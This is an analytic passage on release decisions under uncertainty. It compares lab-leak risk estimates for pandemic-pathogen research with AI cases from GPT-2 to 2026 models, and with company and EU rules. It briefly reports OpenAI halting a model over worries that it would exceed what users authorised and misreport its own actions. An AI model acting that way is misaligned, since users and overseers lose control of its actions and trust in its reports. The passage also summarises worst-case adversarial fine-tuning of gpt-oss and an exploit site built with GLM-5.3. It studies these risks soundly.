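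### Converting the estimates to one unit

Some of the confusion in this debate came from mixing units. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* compares Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure for a whole laboratory with one of Fouchier's for a single worker, which overstates the gap by a factor of ten. Fouchier's figure also covers any onward transmission, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's covers only a pandemic.

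Other estimates cover a whole field of research over many years. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, considered ten laboratories working for ten years. With an escape rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. In their worst case, the escape rate is 2.4% and each escape has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied 30% by the 91% chance of at least one escape to get a 27% chance of a pandemic. But these rates imply 2.4 escapes on average, and each could start a pandemic, so the correct chance is about 51%.

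Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, showed that Fouchier's infection rate of 1 in 1 million could imply a serious risk. With 30 laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one infection reaching the community is 0.03%. If one in ten such infections started a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, and that Klotz had not justified the one-in-ten figure. Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 for extra safety measures was an assumption, and that these measures could not prevent someone from deliberately removing a virus.

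The number of laboratories substantially affects the total risk, but not the risk per laboratory-year. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing similar work in 2017, about half as many as Klotz assumed. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), Klotz used mostly Gryphon's figures and found a risk of 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories over ten years, much lower than the 2014 estimate.

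| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year |
|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | 1 in 140 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's figures | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Klotz, from Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 10 million |
| Fouchier, for any onward transmission | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

The pooled estimate depends heavily on the pooling rule. Combining the higher figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby with the higher figure from Fouchier gives 1 in 2,000 under linear pooling with equal weights and about 1 in 6 million under geometric pooling.

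Under linear pooling, Fouchier's estimate cannot reduce the mean much unless the decision-maker is almost certain that it is right. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures imply about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The decision-maker would need at least 99.94% confidence in Fouchier's analysis to bring the mean below one death. Such confidence would be hard to defend, because Fouchier accepted that one of the main factors was an assumption. An expected-harm rule would therefore have favoured the pause unless each laboratory's work was likely to save many lives. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that it would, since the same money could pay for safer influenza research.

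The US government did not publish a decision of this kind. Gryphon questioned in its report whether anyone could estimate the absolute risk accurately. Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote it, told Undark that people could find support in its 1,021 pages for whatever they already believed. A year later, the National Institutes of Health resumed funding under a new review process. Officials must consider a risk and benefit analysis of each proposal, but they deliberate in private.

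### Early AI cases: GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4

AI developers have faced similar choices with less evidence about accidents or attacks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI did not publish a misuse probability. The staged release let it learn about misuse before the irreversible step of publishing the full model, although the misuse of a small model shows only part of what people might do with a larger one.

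Anthropic stated a clearer rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It had not concluded that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In one small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire biological weapons scored about 2.5 times as high as people who used only the internet.

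This rule depends on an upper bound, much like maxmin expected utility, but it led to a release with safeguards rather than a refusal. That makes it easier to reconcile with expected harm. In the running example, suppose safeguards would prevent three quarters of the harm and reduce the benefit by a tenth. Adding them is worthwhile if the credence in the high misuse probability is above about 0.4%, whereas withholding the model is worthwhile only above 11.4%. A developer who cannot rule out a danger will often have more than 0.4% credence in it.

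The Active Site trial later left the size of any such help uncertain, and waiting for its result would have delayed Anthropic's model by many months.

### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before the release, researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, because others would be able to train it further.

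The altered gpt-oss model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI wrote that these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 applies a capability threshold and the comparison with open models tests marginal risk, but neither gives a probability of harm. OpenAI's "worst case" measured what its own researchers could make the model do, so it left out how many attackers would try, how often they would succeed and how many people they would harm. Later attackers might also have better training methods.

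The threshold is also open to question, since o3 had matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Being weaker than o3 is good evidence of safety only if o3's rating was right.

An expected-harm rule might well have supported the release, since the measured increase in biological capability over existing open models was small. OpenAI would still have needed to estimate the release's benefit and the harm that such an increase could cause. Even a small increase could matter if the distribution of possible harm has a fat tail.

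### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Anthropic warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Like most such statements, the warning describes the size of the possible harm but not its probability.

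Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If other developers were likely to catch up in about seven months, withholding Mythos could give defenders some time but could not prevent the harm indefinitely. Models of early access for defenders describe this situation.

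Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The two-month delay is easy to justify by expected harm if it let defenders fix serious flaws, because Anthropic lost only a small part of the model's useful life. A worst-case rule would also justify the delay, so the decision does not show which rule the company followed.

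The launch also gave a rare demonstration of how reversible a hosted release is. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No developer could have done this with published weights, but the shutdown also meant that honest users lost the service without warning.

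### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3's weights later in 2026 seemed to test these fears. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that the model had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview alarming. More than a month after the release, he saw little public evidence of major harm and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April.

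A wave of critical software flaws, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive repairs across the software industry. Epoch AI had meanwhile used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit such a site, so this shows only one step towards harm.

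A month without a catastrophic attack is weak evidence that an open model is safe. If a model had a 10% chance of causing such an attack in its first year, spread evenly, there would still be a 99% chance of no such attack in the first five weeks. Black October is also hard to interpret. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find the flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, so those discoveries do not show that GLM-5.3 made the internet less safe. Finding a flaw is also a benefit if developers fix it before attackers use it.

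A deeper problem with the comparison with April is that selected defenders had spent months fixing software with Mythos Preview by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. Events after that release therefore cannot show what would have happened if everyone had received a similar model before this work began. If few attacks followed, the early access may have prevented more, or the danger may have been small all along.

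Much of the disagreement is also about the tail. Lambert expected more incidents but not a disaster, while Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom Lambert quotes, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be an actual disaster. They could agree on the most likely outcome and still disagree about the mean. A developer deciding whether to publish would also have to count the many ordinary attacks that fall short of a disaster.

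### OpenAI's halted rollout

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns about whether it would stay within what its users had authorised and report accurately on what it had done. The main worry was therefore harm from the model's own actions rather than deliberate misuse, so this case is closer to the laboratory accidents than to the H5N1 papers.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported OpenAI for withholding a model that had not met its safety threshold. He compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt and called for independent oversight so that outsiders could determine how the company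 had reached its decision.

The comparison with brakes is limited because carmakers know roughly how often brakes fail and what happens when they do, so they can base a standard on expected harm. Outsiders can see that OpenAI enforced its threshold, but without similar figures for the model they cannot judge whether the threshold was too strict or too lenient.

### How the rules differ

Companies' rules can be less cautious than expected utility. In the table, the benefit of release is 1, the harm from misuse is 1,000, and a developer treats a model as dangerous if its misuse probability is above 0.5%. "Restrict" means withholding the model or adding safeguards.

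| Possible misuse probabilities | Threshold, using the most credible value | Threshold, using the highest value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% credence in 0.01%, 10% in 0.8% | Release | Restrict | Release (+0.11) |
| 80% credence in 0.01%, 20% in 0.8% | Release | Restrict | Restrict (−0.68) |
| Known to be 0.2% | Release | Release | Restrict (−1.00) |

The last row matters most for a widely used model. The risk in that row is below the danger threshold and well measured, so both threshold rules allow release, but the expected harm is twice the benefit. A threshold can substitute for expected harm only if whoever sets it considers both the benefit and the harm.

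Marginal risk is an input to the expected-harm calculation and does not replace it. A developer who releases a model because similar ones already exist still needs to weigh the small additional risk against the additional benefit, which may be small for the same reason.

### Uncertainty in company and EU rules

Most frameworks deal with uncertainty by requiring action before a danger is proven. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds, release models in stages and track important risks that they cannot yet measure. It also cites US government guidance that developers should stop if "catastrophic risks are present". Taken literally, that guidance could stop almost any powerful model, because it sets no minimum probability of catastrophe.

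Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before the release of any model with High capability. It also allowed the company to relax those safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, a rule based on marginal risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, to allow for progress between tests.

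The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closest to a general rule on uncertainty. Developers of the most capable models who follow its July 2025 safety and security chapter must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words instead of numbers. They must also define in advance which risks they will accept and include a safety margin. The margin should allow for later improvements in a model's abilities, tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and safeguards that people might get around.

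All of these are reasons to think the measured risk is too low, and an expected-utility maximiser would account for them by raising the mean. If tests typically reveal only half of the true misuse probability, the developer in the running example should raise its estimate from 0.089% to 0.178% and withhold the model. After that correction, it would need a different reason to add a further margin, such as the value of waiting for better evidence or a dislike of unknown odds. The Code does not require developers to separate these reasons, so two companies could report the same margin when one is correcting a biased test and the other is being cautious.
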